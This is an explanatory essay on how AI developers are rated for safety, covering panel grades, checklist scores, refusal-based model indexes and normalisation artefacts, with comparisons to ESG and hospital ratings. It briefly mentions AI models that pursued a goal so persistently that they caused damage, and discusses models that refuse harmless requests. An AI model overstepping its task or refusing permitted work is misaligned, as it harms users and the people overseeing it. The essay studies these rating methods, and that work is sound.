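# Designing AI lab safety ratings that resist gaming and normalisation artefacts

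## How AI developers are rated on safety today

An AI safety rating is a published judgement of how well a developer guards against the harm that its AI models could do. The developers rated, which journalists tend to call AI labs, are the companies that build and release the most capable general-purpose models. A rater might look at whether outside experts test a model before release, whether the developer has written down what it will do if a model proves dangerous, and whether employees can raise concerns without fear of punishment. The model's capability does not count towards the score. The practice is only a few years old. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers disclosure, first appeared in October 2023, and broader ratings of safety practice followed in 2024. Non-profit groups and individuals do most of this work, and developers can choose whether to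 cooperate.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is written for policymakers and the public, and is meant to create "reputational pressure" that offsets the commercial reasons for cutting corners. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds investors, campaigners, and firms that build products on another company's model and could inherit its legal risks. Ratings also matter to regulators because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they will find and control the gravest risks. The law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

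News outlets also report the rankings. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of developers was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark has a stake in that claim, but five of the nine developers did answer the survey.

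### From evidence to a grade

Every rating of this kind follows the same steps, which an invented example can illustrate. A rater comparing two developers, Alder and Birch, first chooses indicators, which are the individual items to be scored. This rater chooses the number of days that outside testers had with a model before its release, and the share of the developer's own safety tests whose results it published. The rater then collects the evidence. Alder gave testers 30 days and published the results of 40% of its tests. Birch gave them 10 days and published the results of 80%.

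Days and percentages can't be added together, so the rater first converts both to one scale, which is called normalisation. If 30 days earns the full 100 points and a shorter period earns proportionally less, Alder scores 100 and 40, and Birch scores 33 and 80. The rater then gives each indicator a weight, which is its share of the total. With each indicator weighted at half, Alder gets 70 and Birch gets 57. A single number that combines several indicators like this is called a composite score.

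Most raters publish the score as a grade, using cut-offs, the scores at which one grade ends and the next begins. If the cut-off for a pass is 50, both Alder and Birch pass. This is a rating because it grades each developer against a standard, whereas a ranking, such as "Alder first, Birch second", gives only a developer's place among the others.

Now suppose the rater had required 60 days of outside testing for full marks instead of 30. Alder's score would fall to 45 and Birch's to 48, so Birch would lead and both would fail, even though neither company had done anything differently. A normalisation artefact is a difference in score or rank caused by the choice of scale rather than by anything a developer did. It can occur even when the rater makes no mistake, since there is a decent case for both 30 days and 60.

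Real ratings have dozens of indicators, so raters group related ones into domains, score each domain, and then combine the scores. Raters differ most in the stage at which they use human judgement.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its Index twice a year and has a panel of experts weigh the evidence. The current edition, Summer 2026, is the fourth. It covers nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai; and Mistral from Europe. The institute chose them based on their models' rankings on a public capability leaderboard and their continued investment, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

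The 37 indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, run by the developer or by outsiders. Current Harms covers results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), privacy, watermarking, military work and the handling of serious incidents. Safety Frameworks concerns the policies that SB 53 also covers. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance & Accountability covers company structure and whistleblower protection. Information Sharing ranges from whether a developer publishes its models' standing instructions to how it responds to proposed laws.

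Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mainly from what developers had published, and used press reports and a 35-question survey to fill gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey. Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence for the domains closest to their expertise and gave every developer one letter grade in each of those domains. They graded against an absolute standard, so all nine developers could in principle earn the same grade. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer could give tests for dangerous abilities far more weight than bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across reviewers. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a domain grade back to the indicators it was based on.

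Each letter grade is then converted to a number on the American grade-point scale: A+ is 4.3, A 4.0, A- 3.7, B+ 3.3, B 3.0, B- 2.7, C+ 2.3, C 2.0, C- 1.7, D+ 1.3, D 1.0, D- 0.7 and F 0. A developer's score in each domain is the mean of the reviewers' grades. For example, if three reviewers give it B, C+ and C, its domain score is (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.43. The overall score is the mean of the six domain scores, so each domain has a weight of one-sixth, whether it has four indicators or ten. The column heads below show the number of indicators in each domain.

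| Developer | Risk Assessment (6) | Current Harms (9) | Safety Frameworks (4) | Existential Safety (4) | Governance & Accountability (4) | Information Sharing (10) | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
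| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

In every row the overall grade is the highest letter whose value the score has reached. Anthropic's 2.66 lies much nearer to a B- than to a C+, but it earns a C+, and OpenAI's 2.28 misses a C+ by 0.02. (In its running text the Future of Life Institute has a C+ for OpenAI, apparently a slip, since its own table and Axios both have a C.)

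If the domain letters follow the same rule, the score behind each one may be up to 0.3 or 0.4 of a point higher than the letter's value, or up to 0.7 higher for an F, so averaging the printed letters gives too low a result. By our calculation, that method gives Anthropic 2.55 instead of 2.66 and Mistral 0.12 instead of 0.33. It also reverses the order of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud's letters match Z.ai's in five domains and are better in Governance & Accountability, so it leads by 0.68 to 0.57 on the letters, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.88 to 0.87. Both the letters and the scores can be correct, because Z.ai may be near the top of several of its letter bands and Alibaba Cloud near the bottom of its own. Any calculation from the printed letters is therefore approximate, and for the lower-placed developers it is rough.

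Mistral, which ranks last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts. It said customers can run and adapt its models themselves and add whatever safety controls their situation requires. The complaint has some force under Current Harms, where one indicator rewards developers for stopping users from training the safeguards out of a model, which is hard to do once users have the model on their own machines. It has very little force under Governance & Accountability, since a company with open models can publish a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other.

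### Scores from a checklist

The non-profit SaferAI fixes in advance much of what the panel leaves open. In their study there, Stelling and her colleagues looked only at the 12 safety frameworks that developers had published after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They broke an ideal framework down into 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria belong to four dimensions (in effect, domains) that count for a quarter each. Risk identification covers which dangers the developer looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

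The researchers score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and define each step in words. A framework gets zero if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with sparse detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm promise scores higher than "we may consider". For having a senior executive in charge of risk, for example, Anthropic got 75%, three developers got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. A few criteria can be met in either of two ways, such as thorough testing in-house or by outsiders, and the researchers count the better one. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. The researchers then published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, 65 for each developer.

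| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
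| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

Unlike the panel's letter grades, these totals can be checked, because each one equals the average of the four dimensions in its row, to within rounding. The median total is 18%. The standard is deliberately high, but that doesn't fully explain the low marks, since a developer that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would reach 54%. Two entries need caution, because SaferAI helped third-placed G42 write its framework, and Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since revised its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

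AI Lab Watch also uses explicit weights, but they were set by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated the site in September 2025. The July 2025 version (AI Lab Watch, 2025) rated seven developers in seven categories, with weights from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. Stein-Perlman based the weights on how much each category matters for safety and how informative its evidence is. Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, and the other four, including Meta, no more than 5%. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, largely because the two raters score different things.

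Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights on his site as "largely judgment calls". In his announcement of the scorecard, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were "much better than nothing" and that he knew of no way to play them down while keeping their value. Another reader asked what a score of 37% means. The same question applies to SaferAI's ratings. Its researchers define 25% and 50% for a single criterion, but they do not define what a total of 34%, averaged over 65 criteria, means.

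These ratings are also not fully independent of one another. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did the grading. For Existential Safety, it used AI Lab Watch's record of published research. When all three organisations rank the same developer first, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between three independent inquiries.

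### Two problems

A developer's safety score can change when its safety has not, either because of how the score is calculated or because the developer aims at what raters measure. Birch overtook Alder because the rater asked for 60 days instead of 30. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point. If a single reviewer had given Alibaba Cloud a D- instead of an F in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017 (calculated here), and the two would have changed places. Aiming at a score can do good if it leads a developer to test and disclose more, as raters hope. But a developer can also game the score, which means raising it without improving the practice it is meant to reflect. Suppose that Birch ran ten safety tests and published eight of the results. By not running the other two tests, it could raise its published share from 80% to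 100% and its score on the 30-day scale from 57 to 67. The public would know no more about its models than before, and Birch itself would know less.

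## What a safety score measures: promises, disclosure, practice or results

The rater that rewarded Birch for dropping two safety tests was measuring disclosure. Other raters measure what a developer has promised, what it does, or how its models behave. All of them call their ratings safety scores.

### Four objects of measurement

Outside testing can illustrate all four. A promise is a developer's written commitment, such as a line in Alder's safety framework guaranteeing testers 30 days with every new model. Disclosure is what Alder publishes about itself, such as a report that names the testers and includes their findings. Practice is what happens inside the company, where testers may have had the full 30 days or only ten, too few to finish. Results are the behaviour of the released model and any harm to the people who use it.

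A developer can do well on one of promises, disclosure, practice and results, and badly on another. SaferAI's researchers point out that xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Another developer might test carefully but not publish the results. A careless developer's model may turn out to be harmless, perhaps simply because it isn't very capable.

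Outsiders rarely see a lab's safety practice directly, so raters infer it from what the lab discloses. A score meant to measure practice therefore partly measures openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work. The table below classifies the institute's six domains and SaferAI's criteria by how each organisation defines them, though some indicators could fit more than one category.

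| Domain or rating | Main object | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Practice | Disclosure: how openly a developer describes its methods for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests |
| Current Harms | Results | Practice: watermarking, privacy, military work, and protection against users who train the safeguards away |
| Safety Frameworks | Commitments | Very little |
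| Existential Safety | Practice | Commitments: the developer's published strategy |
| Governance & Accountability | Practice | Commitments and disclosure: the quality of the whistleblowing policy, and whether the public can read it |
| Information Sharing | Disclosure | Commitments: three of the ten indicators concern pledges or statements that a developer can sign |
| SaferAI's 65 criteria | Commitments | Nothing, since the researchers read only the frameworks |

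The institute separates some of these categories itself. It says that Risk Assessment covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments" and that Current Harms covers "demonstrated safety outcomes". But a single domain often mixes categories. Reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other attempts to suppress dissent. Meta's D+ for Governance & Accountability covers both the policy and the conduct, so a reader who sees only the grade can't separate them.

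### A rating of results

On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a rating of results. The company, which runs independent tests of AI models, gives each model harmful requests along with harmless ones on the same subjects. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that it answers. The requests come from four public sets of tests and a fifth that Artificial Analysis built to check whether refusals hold when a user tries common tricks to get round them.

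The Artificial Analysis Safety Index averages the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests and the rate at which it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. In a hypothetical example, suppose refusals count for two-thirds of the score. A model that refuses every request, harmful or harmless, scores 67. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones scores 90. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, the first model would score higher, at 100 to the second model's 90.

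The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to take a developer's word. But the tests are deliberately narrow. They cover harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They leave out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. Artificial Analysis also mentions recent incidents in which models pursued a goal so persistently that they caused damage. Refusal tests do not capture this, because the person who set the goal may not have asked for anything harmful.

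The index also rates models, not companies. A high score doesn't show whether the developer would hold back a dangerous model, or who at the company could order that. A model's score also depends on the test conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, but runs open ones on its own machines without separate safety filters, because a determined attacker could also run them that way. According to the notes to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, another test of results, a good grade means low risk compared with other available models, within the tested scope, and "not that it is risk free".

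A lab with poor safety practices can still get good results. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud a C- for Current Harms, where reviewers found its benchmark scores stronger than expected, and an F for Risk Assessment, where they found little to assess. The Current Harms grade matters more to a firm choosing a model for a homework app, which mostly needs to know how that model behaves. A regulator worried about next year's models needs to know about the lab's practices, because today's model may be harmless for reasons that won't apply to a more capable one.

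### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI rates Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind about four times Meta's score and the Future of Life Institute also rates DeepMind well above Meta. These ratings may confuse a reader who wants to know which company is safer, but most of the disagreement can be explained.

The ratings disagree mainly for reasons other than timing. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked Meta and DeepMind in opposite orders in earlier ratings published on the same day in July 2025, both reported by TIME. SaferAI gave Meta 22% and DeepMind 20%, while the institute gave Meta a D and DeepMind a C-.

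The weights don't explain it either. DeepMind beats Meta in all seven categories of AI Lab Watch's table and has the higher letter grade in all six domains of the Summer 2026 Index, so no choice of weights in either rating could put Meta ahead.

The difference comes from what each rater scored and read. SaferAI read only the frameworks. Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, and it scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the 12 developers. It also has more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. DeepMind's framework covers more types of danger but relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which score lower than firm promises. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments.

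AI Lab Watch gave credit for research. By our calculation from its categories and weights, DeepMind led Meta by 16.4 points. Risk assessment, where DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%, accounted for 7.6 of those points, and safety research, where they scored 56% and 28%, accounted for another 3.9. So 70% of the gap came from testing that DeepMind had done and research that it had published or supported. SaferAI gave no credit for either unless the company's framework promised it.

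The Future of Life Institute's domain grades support the same conclusion. On the grade-point scale, DeepMind's grade is 1.4 points above Meta's in Information Sharing and 1.3 above in Current Harms. The smallest gap, 0.3, is in Safety Frameworks, the domain that uses SaferAI's indicators. The comparison is loose because the institute's reviewers read newer versions of both frameworks than SaferAI did, but the two organisations nearly agree when they score the same kind of thing.

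Meta's one-point lead over DeepMind at SaferAI is small and depends on the weights, so the two frameworks are about equally good on paper. Meta is ahead in three of the four dimensions, but DeepMind leads by seven points in risk treatment, which covers safeguards. If risk treatment counted for 40% instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions for 20% each, DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0% (calculated here).

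Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted that DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's first edition, in October 2024. That edition also counted model cards and published research. Leaving them out probably reduced DeepMind's lead, but Meta's written policy also improved, and the published totals don't show how much each change contributed. DeepMind told TIME that the 2025 ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true of SaferAI's rating, by design, but it is a weaker complaint against the other two, which count much more of DeepMind's work and rank it above Meta.

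### Disagreement among older ratings

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading raters on the 924 firms that all six had scored in 2014, to find out why their ratings differ so much. The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between credit ratings from different agencies is 0.99.

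Berg and his colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement among raters. They can differ in scope, as when one rater counts lobbying and another leaves it out. They can differ in measurement, using different indicators for the same thing. For example, one might judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits. They can also give the same items different weights.

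An invented case shows how these add up. One rater gives Birch 60 for outside testing and 40 for governance, counts them equally, and arrives at 50. A stricter or better-informed rater might give the testing 80, which would bring the total to 60, so measurement accounts for 10 points. If this second rater also counts testing for 60% and governance for 40%, the total becomes 64, and weight has added 4. Finally, it includes research, which the first rater ignored, scores it at 90, and lets it count for half of the total. The result is 77, and scope has added 13. (Making the changes in a different order would alter the split somewhat.)

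To compare real ratings, Berg and his colleagues first sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate the category weights that best reproduced each rater's overall scores. The estimated weights accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in those scores, depending on the rater. With scores and weights for every category, they could attribute 56% of the disagreement between raters to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight.

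Raters disagreed even on matters of public record. Their scores for whether a firm's chief executive and chair are different people had a correlation of just 0.59. A firm that did well with a rater in one category also tended to do well with the same rater in the others, a "rater effect" that explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The same could happen on an AI safety panel if a reviewer who admires a developer's research scores its governance more generously.

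The split between scope and measurement is less certain than the percentages make it look, because it depends on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the raters and attributed all the disagreement to scope. The small share attributed to weight is more reliable, since the main results also held with a different set of categories and with data from 2017. There are too few AI developers and raters to repeat the analysis on them. Meta and DeepMind are only one pair, but differences in weights did not cause the raters' disagreement there either.

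Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings around one method because that would fix in place an imperfect measure that firms could manipulate.

Hospital ratings disagree even more at the top and bottom. *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores* (Austin, Jha et al., 2015) compared four American systems that advise patients. According to the American Hospital Association, no hospital was a high performer in all four. Of the 844 hospitals that one system rated highly, only 10% were high performers in any other. NEJM Journal Watch reported that three of the systems identified poor performers, and no hospital was on all three lists.

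J. Matthew Austin and his colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to differences in what the systems measure. Austin told The Hospitalist that U.S. News looks for the best centres for the most complicated cases, while the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Score focuses on errors and infections. A hospital can be excellent at difficult surgery and poor at preventing infections, so the two ratings may both be right. But a patient who sees only "best hospital" cannot tell which kind of quality was rated.

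### Can public documents show safety?

DeepMind's complaint is part of a broader argument against ratings like these, which runs as follows:

1. How safe a developer is depends on what it does and how its models behave.
2. Public documents contain what the developer has chosen to say about this.
3. What a developer says and what it does can differ, in either direction.
4. Someone who has only the documents cannot tell when they differ.
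5. Therefore, a score based on public documents cannot show which developer is safer.

SaferAI's researchers accept much of this. They write that they may underrate developers with strong practices but sparse documents, and overrate those with detailed promises but poor follow-through, and that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. They add that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A developer can earn marks for defining the level of danger at which it will act, even if that level is too high to be useful, or for promising an audit, even if it then hires an auditor who lacks the expertise.

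However, the second premise is too strong for some ratings. The Future of Life Institute also uses press reports, court cases and benchmark results. One of the reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which the company did not choose to publish. The argument applies more to SaferAI than to the institute, and hardly at all to Artificial Analysis.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow, because unreliable documents can still be evidence. A developer that has written down exact limits has probably thought about them more than one that hasn't, and California's fines give large developers a reason to keep to what they wrote. It is still unclear how closely good frameworks are linked to lower risk, and SaferAI's researchers assume a link without testing it. The premises do support the claim that a score of this kind directly measures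 commitments and is only weak evidence about safety.

The usual reply is that practices outsiders can't check deserve no credit. If raters gave credit for private assurances, every developer would offer some. SaferAI's researchers say they chose criteria that developers ought to document publicly, and that a detailed promise is valuable partly because it exposes the developer to legal risk.

This seems right as a scoring rule, but it doesn't justify the claim to measure safety. A developer that gets no credit for a secret practice may still have the practice. Some work is also hard to show in public. The Future of Life Institute does not grade how well developers protect their models from theft, because developers rarely disclose enough about it. An evaluator with confidential access, such as METR had for its 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, can see more. If raters should ignore practices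 they can't check, they should also be wary of promises they can't check developers have kept. Such promises earn most of the marks in a framework rating.

### A name that fits

When the Summer 2026 Index came out, Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" and attributed that judgement to independent experts. Those experts had given Anthropic a C+, a grade that combined promises, disclosure, practice and results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, stating that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

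Raters can prevent some of this confusion by naming a rating after what it measures. SaferAI's percentages score framework commitments, but TIME described them as an assessment of "risk management maturity", which suggests that they measure practice. "Refusal index" would be a more accurate name for the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which measures how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Its current name is very similar to that of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies, mostly on other things.

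No short name fits an average of commitments, disclosure, practice and results, so a rater that wants to cover all four can publish a separately named score for each. Meta and DeepMind would then score about the same on commitments, and DeepMind would score higher on the other three.

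## Normalisation: putting different indicators on one scale

Even a rating that covers only practice usually has to combine indicators measured in different units. One might be the number of outside tests a developer commissions in a year, which has no upper limit, and another the share of its staff covered by a whistleblower policy, which can't exceed 100%. Before averaging the two, a rater has to decide how many tests are worth as much as a given share of staff. Every method of normalisation fixes this trade-off, but often nobody notices because it is implicit in a formula.

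### Four formulas

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who compare countries, lists nine normalisation methods. The table shows the four that matter most for AI lab safety ratings. In it, x is a developer's value on one indicator, and the standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean.

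| Method | Formula | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | The relative size of the gaps between developers | The level: the best developer gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however good or bad they are |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | The relative size of the gaps | The level: 0 means average, which may be far from adequate |
| Rank | Position in the order | The order, which one extreme value can't distort | The level and the size of the gaps |
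| Distance to a fixed reference | x / reference value | The level and the size of the gaps | Nothing, if the indicator has a true zero, but the rater has to justify the reference |

Min-max can distort the gaps between developers. One very high value squeezes all the other scores together near 0. If the values are all close, the formula exaggerates their differences, so developers covering 90% and 92% of their staff could score 0 and 1.

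Dividing by a reference value only makes sense when zero means "none". In an example from the OECD, two countries get a score that averages temperature and humidity, each divided by the higher of the two countries' values. From one year to the next, Country A's score rises very slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius but falls very slightly if the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit, because the two scales put zero in different places. Outside tests and staff coverage both have a true zero. A reviewer's mark from 1 to 5 does not. A 4 is twice a 2, but if the rater renumbers the scale from 0 to 4, the same marks become 3 and 1, and the first is now three times the second.

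Raters can also sort values into categories, such as stars or letter grades, but this loses a lot of information. When the Handbook sorts countries by average years of schooling, Norway gets 100 points for 11.9 years and New Zealand gets 80 for 11.7, while Sweden, with 11.4, and Finland, with 10, both get 60.

### How a newcomer can swap two others

Suppose a rater scores three invented developers, A, B and C, giving equal weight to the number of outside tests per year and the percentage of staff covered by a whistleblower policy. The rater then adds a fourth developer, D.

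| Developer | Tests | Staff covered | Min-max, without D | Min-max, with D | Z-score, without D | Z-score, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 45% | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| B | 6 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| C | 2 | 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.27 | −0.94 |
| D | 30 | 20% | | 0.50 | | 0.36 |

Without D, A has the most tests and scores 1 on that indicator. It scores (45 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.625 on staff coverage, so its average is 0.81. Adding D, which has 30 tests, lowers the score for A's ten tests to (10 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 0.29 and its average to 0.46. B's average falls by less because more of it came from staff coverage, where D doesn't affect the scores. A and B therefore swap places although neither lab's results changed. This is called rank reversal, and it also happens here with z-scores.

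This happens because adding D makes each outside test count for less relative to coverage, even though the rater never decided that it should. Without D, the range is 8 tests and 40 points of coverage, so each test is worth 5 points of coverage. A's four extra tests are therefore worth 20 points, more than B's 15-point lead in coverage. With D, the range of tests is 28, so each test is worth about 1.4 points and A's four extra tests are worth less than 6.

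Ranks are more stable in this case, since A and B tie both with and without D. But if D had run 8 tests instead of 30, it would have ranked between A and B on that indicator, pushing B down a place and putting A ahead overall.

A common remedy for extreme values is to trim them. The OECD cites an environmental index that lowered any value above the 97.5th percentile to that level. This can work with well over a hundred countries. With four developers, the usual way of calculating percentiles would lower D's count only from 30 tests to 28.5, and A and B would still swap places.

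### Fixed endpoints

A rater can prevent this by choosing the ends of each scale in advance and keeping them fixed when developers join or leave the ratings. Staff coverage runs naturally from 0 to 100%. For tests, the rater has to pick a top value.

If the scale runs from 0 to 40 tests, B leads with (0.15 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.375 to A's (0.25 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.35. If it runs from 0 to 10, A leads with 0.725 to B's 0.60. Adding D changes neither result, but the rater still decides the order of A and B by choosing the scale. The order switches when the top of the scale is about 27 tests, so a rater who rounds to 25 puts A first, while rounding to 30 puts B first.

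The shape of the scale also affects the ranking. The tenth test of the year probably reveals less than the second, which is a reason to take logarithms, so that going from 2 tests to 4 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. With logarithms and min-max, B leads A by 0.84 to 0.81 before D enters and by 0.70 to 0.61 afterwards. A and B no longer swap places when D enters, but only because taking logarithms puts B ahead from the start.

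With fixed endpoints, the rater chooses the scale instead of leaving it to chance, which is an improvement as long as the rater gives a reason for the choice. Setting the upper endpoint at the most that any developer currently does brings the newcomer problem back. It would be better to base it on evidence about how many tests it takes before further ones stop finding anything new. Often the easiest solution is to use a different indicator. The share of major releases that outsiders tested before launch has natural endpoints at 0 and 100%, and it doesn't reward a developer for simply releasing more models.

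### Hospital stars

The US government rates hospitals almost entirely by comparison with one another. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, gives them one to five stars. As CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) explains, this takes nine steps:

1. CMS selects measures that at least 100 hospitals report. In 2026 there were 52.
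2. It standardises them, so that they share one scale and a higher score is always better.
3. It sorts them into five groups: mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care.
4. It averages each hospital's scores within each group.
5. It combines the group scores into a weighted summary score.
6. It removes hospitals that don't have at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety.
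7. It divides the rest into peer groups. A hospital with at least three measures in all five groups goes into Peer Group 5, one with four such groups into Peer Group 4, and one with three into Peer Group 3.
8. Within each peer group, it sorts the summary scores into five clusters.
9. It gives the highest cluster five stars and the lowest one star, with a cap for hospitals that do badly on safety.

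The sorting in step 8 uses k-means, in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters and the computer moves members between them until each is as tightly packed as possible. Suppose there are two clusters and five hospitals, which score 40, 44, 50, 60 and 62. The hospital with 50 belongs with the lower two, because the average of that cluster is about 45 and the average of the upper pair is 61. If the top two hospitals then fall to 54 and 56, their average drops to 55, which is slightly closer to 50 than the lower cluster's average. The hospital with 50 therefore moves up a cluster even though its score hasn't changed.

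CMS tells hospitals that their star rating can change even if they perform much as they did before, because their peers collectively do better or worse. Of the 2,853 hospitals rated in both 2025 and 2026, 53% kept the same number of stars, 29% gained at least one and 18% lost at least one. These figures don't isolate the effect of peers, because CMS also changed some of the measures.

A hospital's peer group can also change. In 2026 CMS added a new measure of deaths across the whole hospital. According to CMS, this gave 58 hospitals a third mortality measure. They already had enough measures in the other four measure groups, so they were placed in Peer Group 5 instead of Peer Group 4. Another 257 were placed in Peer Group 4 instead of Peer Group 3. These changes depended only on whether a hospital had a score on the new measure, not on how good the score was. In Peer Group 5, 78% of hospitals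 have at least 100 beds and half are teaching hospitals, compared with 7% and 9% in Peer Group 4. The score needed for each star also differs between peer groups, so the same summary score can earn a different number of stars after a move.

CMS uses peer groups to compare similar hospitals, and a small rural hospital does differ from a large urban one in its patients and services. But a patient may be choosing between those two hospitals. CMS doesn't publish hospitals' peer groups because it concluded, partly on the advice of patients and families, that the information would confuse people. A patient looking at two four-star hospitals therefore can't tell whether CMS compared them with the same peers.

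This system would work badly for AI developers. There are too few of them to form peer groups, and k-means always produces as many clusters as the analyst specifies. If nine developers were sorted into five clusters, at least one would get five stars, even if all nine were dangerous.

### Scores relative to an industry

Corporate sustainability raters have to compare steelworks with software firms. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), which one of the largest of these raters used until March 2026, deals with this by rescaling each company's average score within its industry:

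industry-adjusted score = 10 × (company's score − industry minimum) / (industry maximum − industry minimum)

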